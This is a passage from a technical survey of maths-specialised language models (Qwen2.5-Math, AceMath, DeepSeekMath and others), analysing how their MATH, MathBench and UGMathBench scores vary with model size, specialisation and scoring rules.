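The Qwen Team followed much the same steps with more data, releasing Qwen2-Math and, a month later, Qwen2.5-Math, each in 1.5B, 7B and 72B sizes. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, the training set for Qwen2-Math had about 700 billion tokens, nearly six times as many as DeepSeek's. Like DeepSeek, the team used a repeatedly retrained classifier to find web pages, and it graded their quality with a 0.5B model. It then used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a general chat model, to extract and improve questions and answers from this material and to write new ones.

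Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialised model from the previous generation, generated additional training data for Qwen2.5-Math. With more web pages, books and code, the collection grew to over a trillion tokens. The base models' MATH scores rose by 5 to 6 points at every size. The Qwen Team credits the new collection, but the team also started from newer general models, so the gain does not measure the effect of the data alone.

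The team also built a reward model, which reads a problem with a solution and outputs a single number. For Qwen2.5-Math it trained this model on 618,000 problems with six solutions each. For each pair of a correct solution $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$, training minimised

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's output and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This pushes the scores of correct solutions above those of wrong ones. The reward model had three uses:

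- **Choosing tuning data.** The best model so far wrote several solutions to each problem. If the problem had a known answer, the team discarded solutions that got it wrong. Otherwise it took the result of a weighted vote as the answer. It then kept the solutions that the reward model rated highest, which gave 2 million solutions in English and 500,000 in Chinese.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The reward for each answer was $\sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1)$, where $r_m$ is the reward model's score and $r_v$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Every correct answer therefore earned between 0 and 1 and every wrong one between −1 and 0, with the reward model ranking the answers within each range. The team trained only on the 66,000 problems for which two to five of eight trial answers were correct.
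- **Choosing a final answer.** Best-of-eight with the reward model raised the 7B model's MATH score from 83.6% to 88.5%. The reward model has 72B parameters, however, so the combined system is no longer small.

Qwen2.5-Math can also write a Python program in the middle of a solution, run it and continue from the result. This helps when the model has the right method but would make arithmetic mistakes.

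The table compares tuned models' scores on MATH, with one answer per problem. The scores with Python come from Qwen's announcement and differ by up to 0.3 points from those in the technical report's table. The scores for the general Qwen2.5 models come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*.

| Parameters | Qwen2, general (%) | Qwen2-Math (%) | Qwen2.5, general (%) | Qwen2.5-Math (%) | Qwen2.5-Math with Python (%) |
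|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.1 | 69.4 | 55.2 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| 7B | 52.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| 72B | 69.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 87.8 |

### What the last tenfold increase in size adds

Increasing Qwen2.5-Math from 1.5B to 7B parameters, nearly fivefold, adds 7.8 points without Python and 5.6 with it. A further tenfold increase, to 72B, adds only 2.3 points without Python and 2.5 with it. The 2.3-point gain is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it removes only about a seventh of the 7B model's errors, whereas the step from 1.5B to 7B removes about a third of the 1.5B model's errors.

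Size mattered more before tuning. The 7B and 72B base models of Qwen2.5-Math score 55.4% and 66.8%, a gap of 11.4 points. The gap probably narrowed after tuning partly because both sizes learned from solutions that large models had written or selected. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues similarly found that extra solutions brought models of different quality closer together.

The tenfold increase in size helps more on other tests than on MATH. Without Python, it adds 7.4 points on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and 8.9 on science and technical questions. Python can make up for some of the difference in size. The 7B model averages 67.4% over seven tests with Python, close to the 72B model's 68.2% without it.

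The benefit of specialisation shrinks with size in both generations. Specialisation adds 44 points at 1.5B, 22 at 7B and 15 at 72B in Qwen2, and 21, 8 and 3 points in Qwen2.5. The benefit fell so much between generations because the general models improved, partly by training on the specialised models' data. In Qwen2, the specialised 1.5B model matched the general 72B model, which is 48 times its size. In Qwen2.5, the specialised 7B model matched the general 72B model, and the specialised 1.5B model was only about level with the general 7B.

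Qwen2-Math 1.5B matches the general Qwen2 72B on MATH, but not on average over the seven tests, where it scores 53.3% and the general 72B model scores 59.0%. Qwen2-Math 7B comes close to the general 72B model, with an average of 58.5%. Specialisation also lowered the larger Qwen2 models' scores on science and technical questions, by more than 4 points at both 7B and 72B.

The Qwen Team removed training problems that closely resembled test problems, including one from MATH's own training set that differed from a test problem only in the divisor. Even so, researchers later questioned what MATH scores measure.

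### AceMath

Better tuning could still improve on these models without further pre-training. For *AceMath*, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2024, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned the Qwen2.5-Math base models in two stages. The first stage used about 3 million examples of code, mathematics and general requests, and the second used 1.6 million maths examples. They expected a model to learn more from worked maths solutions if it could already follow instructions and reason about many subjects. Skipping the first stage lowered average accuracy by about one point.

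Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct generated most of the maths solutions used to train AceMath, so AceMath is partly a distillation of the model it was competing with. A weaker teacher would have done nearly as well. When Liu and colleagues tuned a general 7B base model only on answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model, its average score fell by 1.1 points.

The averages below cover seven tests: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, a college-entrance exam, two sets of undergraduate-level problems (Minerva Math and College Math), and the science and technical questions. For all scores, the models gave one answer per question and did not use Python.

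| Model | Parameters | Average of seven tests (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath | 1.5B | 60.0 | 76.8 |
| AceMath | 7B | 67.2 | 83.1 |
| AceMath | 72B | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B | 56.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | 62.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72B | 68.2 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (general) | 405B | 64.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | unpublished | 67.4 | 81.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | unpublished | 65.6 | 78.3 |

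AceMath 7B scores within about a point of GPT-4o and of a specialised model ten times its size. It scores slightly lower than Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH but leads it overall, mostly because of higher scores on Minerva Math (51.1% to 37.1%) and College Math (56.6% to 46.8%).

Some caution is needed with these averages, because the two teams report very different results for GPT-4o. The Qwen Team gives the same version of GPT-4o an average of 62.0% on the same seven tests. Five of the seven scores are identical, but the Qwen Team reports 36.8% on Minerva Math, compared with NVIDIA's 50.7%, and 64.2% on the science and technical questions, compared with NVIDIA's 87.9%. Qwen2.5-Math 7B is therefore slightly ahead of GPT-4o by the Qwen Team's figures and 4.5 points behind by NVIDIA's. Differences in how the teams ran the tests probably explain the discrepancy and could also account for part of AceMath's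 lead on Minerva Math.

Liu and colleagues also made a fairly well-controlled measurement of what maths pre-training adds, by applying their tuning to both the general Qwen2.5 base models and the maths-specialised ones.

| Parameters | Average from general base (%) | Average from maths base (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.8 | 60.0 | 8.2 |
| 7B | 64.2 | 67.2 | 3.0 |
| 72B | 71.1 | 71.8 | 0.7 |

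With the same tuning, extra maths pre-training makes a large difference at 1.5B but almost none at 72B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are inherently better at mathematics and so need less of this training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports a similar pattern. Adding the GSM8K and MATH training problems near the end of pre-training improved Meta's 8B model by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the improvement at 405B was negligible.

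In 2022, by contrast, training on maths text had raised Minerva's MATH scores more at 540B than at 8B. The starting models probably explain the difference. Minerva's base, PaLM, scored under 9% on MATH even at 540B. The general Qwen2.5 models had already trained on the data made for Qwen2.5-Math, so a large one had little to gain from more of it.

All these models still failed most of the hardest contest problems. With one answer per question, Qwen2.5-Math 72B solved nine of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, AceMath 72B six and Claude 3.5 Sonnet four. Liu and colleagues attributed AceMath's difficulty with highly complex problems to training on short solutions, a limitation that reasoning models soon overcame.

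### Does a 7B specialist beat a 405B general model by 30 points?

When compared at the same training stage, Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, a general model 58 times its size, differ on MATH by much less than the 30 points often claimed in the smaller model's favour. The 30-point gap comes from two genuine scores, 83.6% for the instruction-tuned 7B model and 53.8% for the base 405B model. An unofficial website called *Qwen Math*, for example, compares these scores and presents the gap as the clearest proof that specialised training can overcome scale.

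| Model | Parameters | Base, MATH (%) | Instruction-tuned, MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | 55.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (general) | 7B | 49.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1 (general) | 405B | 53.8 | 73.8 |

The specialised 7B model leads by 1.6 points as a base model, which is within sampling error, and by 9.8 points after tuning. The website makes a similar mistake when it says that the new 7B model easily beats Qwen2-Math-72B, which it lists at 51.1%. That is the score of the general Qwen2-72B base model. The tuned Qwen2-Math-72B scores 84.0%, slightly higher than the new 7B model.

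The 9.8-point gap is between scores from two developers, who may have run the test differently. The Qwen Team also tested the smaller tuned Llama models and got lower scores than Meta did, with 47.2% against 51.9% for the 8B model and 65.7% against 68.0% for the 70B model. If the same holds for the 405B model, the true gap is somewhat larger than 9.8 points, but still far below 30.

Specialisation also explains only part of the gap. After tuning, the general Qwen2.5 7B model already scores 1.7 points higher than Llama-3.1-405B, and specialisation adds the other 8.1. A shortage of maths text is probably not the main reason for Llama's lower score. About a quarter of its 15.6 trillion training tokens, or nearly four trillion, were mathematics and reasoning, although this category is broader than the trillion-token collection used to train Qwen2.5-Math. Differences in tuning probably matter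 more. Meta chose a relatively simple procedure and avoided more complex reinforcement learning, while the Qwen Team tuned its specialised models on millions of maths solutions and then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

The 7B model's advantage also depends on the test. The tuned Llama-3.1-405B averages about 2 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math 7B across the seven tests in NVIDIA's comparison. It scores much higher on Minerva Math (54.0% to 37.1%) and on the science and technical questions (83.1% to 71.9%). AceMath 7B has a higher average than the Llama model but also scores lower than it on both of those tests.

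## May 2024: a test arranged by school stage

*MathBench* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that runs from arithmetic to college mathematics and reported scores for more than 20 open-weight and closed models. Such a test can show at what level of ordinary schooling a larger model starts to help, which GSM8K's word problems and MATH's competition problems cannot. Newer models have since superseded all the models tested, but the results are still useful because one team scored five general families, each in two or three sizes, and eight maths-specialised models under the same rules.

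### Questions and strict scoring

MathBench has 3,709 questions in five stages: arithmetic, primary school, middle school, high school and college. Of these, 2,209 test theory, such as definitions and theorems, and 1,500 are application problems, 300 per stage. The application problems outside the arithmetic stage are split evenly between English and Chinese, and about 60% of the theory questions are in Chinese.

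Most of the application problems for older students come from exams, including the American SAT and China's college entrance exam. For the primary stage, Liu and colleagues translated GSM8K test questions into Chinese or changed their numbers. They warned that about 19% of all the questions came from public datasets, which models might have been trained on.

Models write out their own answers to the arithmetic and primary application problems. All other questions are multiple choice, usually with four options. A model answers each of these questions four times, with the options in a different order each time, and earns credit only if all four answers are right. *MMBench* (2023) introduced this rule, called CircularEval, for models that interpret images, partly because such models may pick some option letters more often than others. The resulting score is a form of effective accuracy in which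 only the order of the options varies.

Strict scoring almost eliminates the benefit of guessing. A model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time under ordinary scoring, but its chance of being right four times in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% under ordinary scoring and 50.2% under the strict rule. A model that always picks the same letter would score zero under the strict rule.

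The strict rule also tends to widen the gap between small and large models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compares both kinds of scoring for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 on spatial questions. On one test, ordinary scoring gave the smallest version 71.0% and the largest 80.1%, while strict scoring gave them 48.0% and 72.4%. The gap also widened on the other two tests, though by less. Some of the size effects in MathBench may therefore come from larger models answering more consistently.

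### What a tenfold increase in size added

The table gives average scores for the general chat models. The last column assumes a log-linear trend between the smallest and largest model in each family, so that families with different size ranges can be compared.

| Family | Parameters | Application (%) | Theory (%) | Application gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 6B, 34B | 17.2, 31.6 | 31.8, 54.6 | 19 |
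| DeepSeek | 7B, 67B | 22.3, 40.3 | 21.8, 66.0 | 18 |
| Qwen | 7B, 14B, 72B | 27.7, 39.5, 49.7 | 40.2, 58.7, 77.2 | 22 |
| InternLM2 | 7B, 20B | 34.1, 42.1 | 52.8, 53.4 | 18 |
| Llama-3 | 8B, 70B | 36.7, 56.4 | 52.1, 67.2 | 21 |

On application problems, a tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 20 points in every family, even though the five developers used different data and training methods. A few months later, the last tenfold increase in size added only 2.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH.

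However, the smallest models in each family, all between 6B and 8B, scored from 17.2% to 36.7%, so the choice of developer mattered about as much as a tenfold increase in size. Large gaps between models of similar size have persisted. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B scored 78.3% on Grade 8 maths and the older Phi-3 3.8B scored 2.5%.

Llama-3-8B beat Yi-34B on application problems at all five stages, with less than a quarter of the parameters. Yi-34B was slightly ahead on theory. Language explains much of this difference. On theory and application combined, excluding arithmetic, Llama-3-8B led by 50.5% to 38.8% in English, and Yi-34B led by 42.7% to 33.9% in Chinese. MathBench's overall averages can therefore mislead a user who needs only one language.

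In a short section on model size, Liu and colleagues write that most families follow "the Scaling Law", citing the steady gains of Qwen, Yi and the maths-specialised MAmmoTH. They add that small models can also do well, citing DeepSeekMath 7B. Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling law in 2020 as a formula for how pre-training loss falls as models grow. Liu and colleagues did not fit a formula to their scores, and two or three sizes per family are too few to test one. The Qwen scores also depart from a log-linear trend. Doubling the size from 7B to 14B added 11.8 points, while the fivefold increase from 14B to 72B added only 10.2.

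In three of the five families, larger models improved more on theory than on application. DeepSeek's theory score rose by 44 points. This may simply be because larger models store more mathematical facts. In a sample of errors from seven models, Liu and colleagues attributed 78% of the mistakes on theory questions to misunderstood concepts. But when they put the relevant textbook facts in the prompt, Qwen-72B-Chat's accuracy on 200 questions rose only from 29.8% to 33.4%, which could be chance.

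Greater consistency may also explain part of the gain on theory. DeepSeek 7B scored 21.8%, less than random guessing would earn under ordinary scoring, so the strict score probably understates its knowledge.

### Which stages gained most from size

MathBench's main advantage over earlier tests is that it makes it possible to see how much larger models gain at each level of difficulty. The next table breaks the results down this way for the five families and for Qwen2, which Alibaba released shortly after the paper. The Qwen2 scores come from Ecosyste.ms' *MathBench* page, a copy of the project's results from mid-2024. The families are ordered by their smallest model's application average.

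| Family | Increase in size | Smallest model's average (%) | Arithmetic (points) | Primary (points) | Middle (points) | High (points) | College (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 6B to 34B | 17.2 | 15.4 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 7B to 67B | 22.3 | 13.7 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 17.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen | 7B to 72B | 27.7 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 31.7 | 22.7 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2 | 7B to 20B | 34.1 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
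| Llama-3 | 8B to 70B | 36.7 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2 | 7B to 72B | 53.4 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 21.3 |

In the weaker families, size helped much more with primary problems than with college ones. Yi's gain of 3.4 points at college level is less than twice its standard error and could be chance. The pattern reversed in families with stronger small models. Qwen2-7B already solved 80.7% of the primary problems, which left the 72B model little room to improve, but the college score rose from 25.0% to 46.3%. InternLM2 only partly fits this pattern, probably because its larger model is only about three times the size of its smaller one.

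The likely reason is that size makes little visible difference on problems that are easy for both models or far too hard for both. Greater size helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty, and this range shifts towards harder problems as training improves.

Relative changes can give the opposite impression. Liu and colleagues state that the gap between Llama-3-8B and ChatGLM3-6B, a model from another Chinese developer, grows with difficulty, from 44% in arithmetic to 724% at college level. But the college scores were 14.0% and 1.7%, a gap of 12.3 points, which is smaller than the 16.7-point gap in arithmetic. Qwen's college score more than tripled from 7B to 72B, but the larger model still failed 81% of the problems.

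The fall in scores between primary and middle school is also hard to interpret because the format changes at the same point, from a single written answer to four rounds of multiple choice. Llama-3-8B's drop from 71.0% to 25.0% therefore reflects both harder mathematics and stricter scoring.

On arithmetic, access to a Python interpreter helped more than a larger model size. It raised InternLM2-Chat-7B's accuracy from 53.0% to 87.3%, higher than any model, open or closed, scored without one. The interpreter slightly lowered its accuracy on college application problems, where the hard part is usually choosing a method.

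Topics within a stage also differed in difficulty. The chat models averaged 26.0% accuracy on single-variable integration, 31.9% on single-variable differentiation and 44.2% on eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The paper gives no topic scores for individual models, so it cannot show whether size matters more in calculus than in linear algebra.

### What the maths-specialised models gained

The specialised models differed from each other even more than the general ones did.

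| Model | Type | Parameters | Application (%) | Theory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | general | 7B | 22.3 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeekMath, instruction-tuned | maths | 7B | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeekMath, after reinforcement learning | maths | 7B | 50.3 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek | general | 67B | 40.3 | 66.0 |
| InternLM2 | general | 7B | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| InternLM2-Math | maths | 7B | 37.7 | 56.0 |
| InternLM2 | general | 20B | 42.1 | 53.4 |
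| InternLM2-Math | maths | 20B | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| MetaMath-Llemma | maths | 7B | 24.9 | 31.2 |
| MAmmoTH | maths | 7B | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| MAmmoTH | maths | 13B | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| MAmmoTH | maths | 70B | 24.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3 | general | 70B | 56.4 | 67.2 |

DeepSeekMath was the best of the specialised models. After reinforcement learning, it beat the general DeepSeek 67B by 10 points on application problems and 4 on theory, with about a tenth of the parameters. It trailed Llama-3-70B by 6 points on application problems but led by 3 on theory. The application gap was 2.7 points at primary level and 11 at college level. The language of the question mattered here too, with Llama-3-70B ahead by 70.7% to 58.9% in English and DeepSeekMath ahead by 57.4% to 49.5% in Chinese.

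Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeekMath's application average by 9.4 points, compared with 4.9 points on MATH. Shao and colleagues had found that it mainly made correct answers more consistent, which raises scores under a strict scoring rule. But consistency can't fully explain the larger gain, because scores also rose by 7 points in arithmetic and 9 at primary level, where the model answers only once.

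Specialisation helped InternLM2, a family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, much less. At 7B it added 3 to 4 points on both parts of the test. At 20B it made no difference to the application average, because a gain of 6 points at middle-school level offset losses in arithmetic and at primary level. On theory, the 20B specialist scored 11 points higher than the general 20B model. This may be partly because the general model did poorly, scoring only 0.6 points higher than the general 7B. Six of MathBench's ten authors also worked on InternLM-Math, but there is no sign in the results that the test favoured it.

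The base models show even more clearly that maths specialisation does not always improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues scored them by the probability they assigned to each option, so their results are not comparable with the chat scores. InternLM2's maths base models averaged lower on application problems than its general ones, with 41.0% against 47.1% at 7B and 45.4% against 49.9% at 20B. But DeepSeekMath's 7B base model scored 52.4%, compared with 46.3% for the general DeepSeek 67B base model.

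MAmmoTH, a 2023 family of Llama 2 models tuned on worked maths solutions, did worst. Its 70B model averaged 24.7% on application problems, below the general-purpose Qwen-7B-Chat. It solved 60.0% of the primary problems, close to Qwen-14B-Chat's 61.7%, but only 11.0% of the middle-school problems, where Qwen-14B-Chat scored 39.0%. The tuning seems to have helped with word problems but not with exam questions, although difficulty with the multiple-choice format may have contributed. MAmmoTH-70B also scored slightly lower than the general-purpose InternLM2-Chat-7B in English alone, with theory included (40.9% to 42.6%), so weakness in Chinese does not fully explain the result.

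Even specialised models with nearly the same name could differ greatly in accuracy. In *InternLM-Math-Plus*, Wu (2024) announced a new version of the InternLM maths models on May 28, 2024, eight days after the MathBench paper appeared. InternLM reports that the 7B model's MATH score rose from 34.6% to 53.0% and the 20B model's from 37.7% to 53.8%. A new 1.8B model scored 37.0%, about the same as the previous 20B model.

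The label "maths model" therefore meant only that a developer had given a model extra training on mathematics. When the same developer offered a general chat model of the same size, the specialised one was better on theory and at least as good on application problems, but there were only three such pairs. The label was a poor guide across developers, since the general Llama-3-8B beat half of the eight specialised models on application problems, including one nearly nine times its size. Someone choosing a model would have learned more from the quality of the starting model, the amount of maths text used in training and how closely the tuning problems resembled the intended work.

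### Closed models and the next general models

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest averages, with 70.9% on application problems and 87.0% on theory. On application problems, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 63.0%, an earlier version of GPT-4 scored 58.8%, and Qwen1.5-110B, the largest chat model that Liu and colleagues list as open-weight, scored 58.4%. They list DeepSeek-V2 (59.9%) as closed because they used it through DeepSeek's service, although DeepSeek had published its weights.

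GPT-4o's advantage was mostly on hard problems. It scored only 1.7 points higher than Llama-3-70B at primary level, but 20 points higher at college level (54.0% to 34.0%). Someone who wanted help with primary-school word problems had little reason to pay for a closed model, but on college problems the best closed model was much better than any open-weight chat model in the comparison.

General open-weight models improved within weeks. According to Ecosyste.ms, the general model Qwen2-7B scored 53.4% on application problems and 78.4% on theory, ahead of DeepSeekMath on both. It also beat the first-generation Qwen-72B-Chat, which is ten times its size. Qwen2-72B scored 67.0% on application problems, 3.9 points behind GPT-4o, and 88.8% on theory, slightly higher than GPT-4o.

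Size did not help every new family as much. Yi-1.5, the successor to Yi, scored 51.1% at 9B and 52.2% at 34B, a difference within sampling error. In the original Yi family, the 34B model had scored 14.4 points higher than the 6B model. From Yi to Yi-1.5, the smaller model's average tripled, while the 34B model's rose by about two thirds.

Developers kept using MathBench after the models first tested on it were obsolete. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) includes it among the tests on which Ling-1T, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, did particularly well. Closed models are also now far better than GPT-4o. By September 2026, *TCSAlgBench* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 100% on that year's AIME.

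## An undergraduate test of 23 models, January 2025

MathBench had only 300 college-level application problems, all multiple choice. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 open-weight and four closed models on 5,062 university homework problems, each in three versions with different numbers. The larger test gives more reliable estimates of how much size improves accuracy within a model family, and the three versions show whether larger models are also more consistent.

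### Homework problems with changing numbers

The problems come from the online homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Each one is a short program that draws numbers at random and works out the matching answer, so that students can't copy from each other. One program picks a whole number $a$ from 2 to 10 and asks for the integral

$$\int x^{2a-1}\cos(x^a)\,dx$$

Whatever $a$ is, the solution is to substitute $u = x^a$ and integrate by parts, so every version needs the same method.

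Xu and colleagues left out problems with images or fixed numbers. They then removed 9,382 near-duplicates from the remaining 14,444 problems. The final set covers 16 subjects, and about a third of the problems are calculus. "Undergraduate" is a loose label, since 18% of the problems are arithmetic or basic algebra.

Problems have an average of 2.77 blanks, and a version counts as solved only if the whole answer is right. The prompts included no solved examples (a zero-shot test). The models always generated the most probable next token and could write at most 2,048 tokens. A rule-based program compared their final answers with the correct ones.

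Some problems were unsuitable for language models, for instance because they referred to variables from an earlier problem. Xu and colleagues checked 300 versions by hand and found 19 unsuitable ones. They drew the 300 only from problems that OpenAI's o1-mini had failed at least once, which made up 44% of the test, so they estimate that about 2.7% of the whole test is flawed. These flaws lower every model's score slightly but hardly affect comparisons between model sizes.

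### Average and effective accuracy

Let $c_{i,v}$ be 1 if a model solves version $v$ of problem $i$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ problems and $V = 3$ versions, average accuracy (AAcc) and effective accuracy (EAcc) are

$$\text{AAcc} = \frac{1}{NV}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v=1}^{V} c_{i,v} \qquad\qquad \text{EAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{v=1}^{V} c_{i,v}$$

The product is 1 only if the model solves all three versions. Two further measures follow from these, the reasoning gap $\Delta$ and the robustness efficiency (RE):

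$$\Delta = \text{AAcc} - \text{EAcc} \qquad\qquad \text{RE} = \frac{\Delta}{\text{EAcc}}$$

Despite its name, a lower robustness efficiency is better.

Suppose two models each attempt five problems:

| Problem | Versions solved by model A | Versions solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both models solve nine of 15 versions, for an average accuracy of 60%. Model A solves two problems in every version, which gives it an effective accuracy of 40%, a gap of 20 points and a robustness efficiency of 50%. Model B has an effective accuracy of 60% and no gap.

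Only problems with mixed results contribute to the gap. A problem solved in two of its three versions adds two thirds of a problem, and one solved in a single version adds one third. The share of problems with mixed results is therefore between $1.5\Delta$ and $3\Delta$. For o1-mini, whose gap is 11.7 points, this is between 18% and 35% of the test. The hand-checked sample suggests a figure near the bottom of this range. o1-mini had solved 44 of the sample's 100 problems in at least one version, which works out at about 19% of all problems.

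Xu and colleagues treat a gap of zero as the mark of true reasoning, which seems too strict. Someone who knows the right method for every problem but makes a careless slip in one version out of ten, at random, would have an average accuracy of 90% and an effective accuracy of $0.9^3$, or 73%. That 17-point gap is larger than any model's in the test. Calculation errors were also the most common kind in o1-mini's sample. On one compound interest problem, it used the right formula but got a logarithm slightly wrong, then made a mistake in the division, and answered 81.56 years instead of 81.65.

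The gap was meant partly to expose contamination, since a model that had memorised one version should do worse on the others. Xu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on general maths data mixed with some of the test problems from one version. Raising the leaked share from 5% to 20% widened the gap only from 3.4 to 4.6 points, so the gap is not a very sensitive measure of contamination. None of the 23 models did clearly better on one version, as each model's scores on the three versions differed by no more than 1.7 points.

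Xu and colleagues planned to release new versions of *UGMathBench* once leading open-weight models came close to full marks. The dataset was last updated on February 26, 2025, according to its Hugging Face page. The problems and answers have been public since then, and newer models may have trained on them.

### Points gained per tenfold increase

The table shows the four general families and one maths-specialised family with more than one size. The last column gives the gain in effective accuracy from the smallest to the largest model, divided by the base-10 logarithm of their size ratio. For Llama-3, that is $(23.27 - 8.91)/\log_{10}(70/8)$, or 15.2 points per tenfold increase in size.

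| Family | Parameters | Average accuracy (%) | Effective accuracy (%) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 8B, 70B | 16.55, 33.62 | 8.91, 23.27 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2 | 7B, 72B | 36.38, 47.76 | 25.15, 35.78 | 10.5 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B, 34B | 26.25, 34.29, 37.61 | 15.23, 21.12, 24.34 | 12.1 |
| Mistral | 7B, 12B, 22B, 123B | 10.56, 25.08, 40.22, 56.01 | 4.44, 15.43, 28.84, 45.04 | 32.6 |
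| Qwen2-Math | 7B, 72B | 43.73, 57.03 | 32.46, 45.85 | 13.2 |

With 5,062 problems, the standard error of an effective accuracy is at most 0.7 points, so chance can't explain any of these gains.

Excluding Mistral, a tenfold increase in size added between 10 and 15 points, less than the roughly 20 points in MathBench. The gain also depends on the test, even for the same models. Qwen2-Math-72B led the 7B version by 13.4 points on the homework problems but by only 8.9 on MATH, probably because its high score on MATH left less room to show an advantage.

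### Was the improvement steady?

Xu and colleagues conclude that models in the same series improved steadily with size, from 7B to around 100B parameters. Effective accuracy rose with all eight increases in model size in the table, but three of the five families have only two sizes, too few to show whether the improvement was steady.

Gains slow sharply across Yi-1.5's three sizes. Going from 6B to 9B added 5.9 points, while the nearly fourfold increase from 9B to 34B added only 3.2. MathBench also found the 9B and 34B models almost level, which suggests that the slowdown is real.

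Accuracy rises much more steeply with size across Mistral's four models, but they are separate releases that were not trained in the same way. The 7B model belongs to a line that began in 2023, while the three larger ones came out in July and September 2024. Part of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from newer training.

Mathstral, a maths-specialised model built on Mistral 7B, has an effective accuracy of 17.9%, compared with 4.4% for the general 7B model and 15.4% for the newer general 12B model. More maths training therefore raised the 7B model's accuracy at least as much as moving to the 12B model did. The curve probably starts so low because the general 7B model had learned little mathematics for its size.

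DeepSeek's two general chat models both have about 16B parameters, so they should not be among the series that Xu and colleagues list as improving with size. DeepSeek-MoE-16B scored 1.96% and the newer DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 5.69%, but that difference comes from something other than total size. Both are mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 3B active parameters, which may help to explain why they scored below most of the dense 7B models.

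The developer mattered more than a tenfold increase in size. Among the general chat models with 7B or 8B parameters, Mistral scored 4.4%, Llama-3 8.9% and Qwen2 25.2%. This spread of nearly 21 points is larger than the gain from 8B to 70B in Llama-3 (14.4 points) or from 7B to 72B in Qwen2 (10.6 points). Qwen2-7B scored 1.9 points higher than Llama-3-70B.

Qwen2-7B and Yi-1.5-34B scored about the same. Yi leads by 1.2 points on average accuracy, and Qwen2 leads by 0.8 points on effective accuracy. Both differences are within sampling error.

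### Larger models were not much more consistent

Xu and colleagues also report that larger models reason more robustly, citing a fall in robustness efficiency as size increases, for example from 86% to 44% in Llama-3 and from 45% to 33% in Qwen2. But the reasoning gap grew from 7.6 to 10.4 points in Llama-3 and from 11.2 to 12.0 in Qwen2, and stayed at about 11 in Qwen2-Math.

Across the whole test, every model with an average accuracy above 20% had a gap between 9.6 and 13.3 points. A larger model reliably solves some problems that a smaller one solved only in certain versions. It also solves some versions of problems that the smaller one could not solve at all, so the number of borderline problems stays about the same. Robustness efficiency falls mainly because a similar gap is divided by a higher effective accuracy.

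The measure is still useful, because a model that gets a third of its correct answers from problems it solves unreliably is less dependable than one that gets a sixth of them that way, even if their gaps are equal. The gap alone would be more misleading. DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the weakest model in the test, has the smallest gap (3.85 points) because it gave few correct answers and so had little room to be inconsistent.

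Effective accuracy is probably the easiest of these measures to use when choosing a model. Qwen2-72B gets nearly half of all versions right, but it solves only 36% of the problems with every set of numbers tested.

### What the specialised models gained

Six of the open-weight models were maths-specialised, five of them with 7B parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy (%) | Effective accuracy (%) |
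|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, instruction-tuned | 7B | 23.89 | 13.61 |
| Mathstral | 7B | 28.51 | 17.94 |
| NuminaMath | 7B | 29.80 | 18.81 |
| DeepSeekMath, after reinforcement learning | 7B | 29.19 | 19.24 |
| Qwen2-Math | 7B | 43.73 | 32.46 |
| Qwen2-Math | 72B | 57.03 | 45.85 |

At 7B, specialisation raised Qwen2's effective accuracy by 7.3 points. Using the general family's gain of 10.5 points per tenfold increase, this is worth about as much as making the general model five times larger:

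$$10^{7.3/10.5} \approx 5$$

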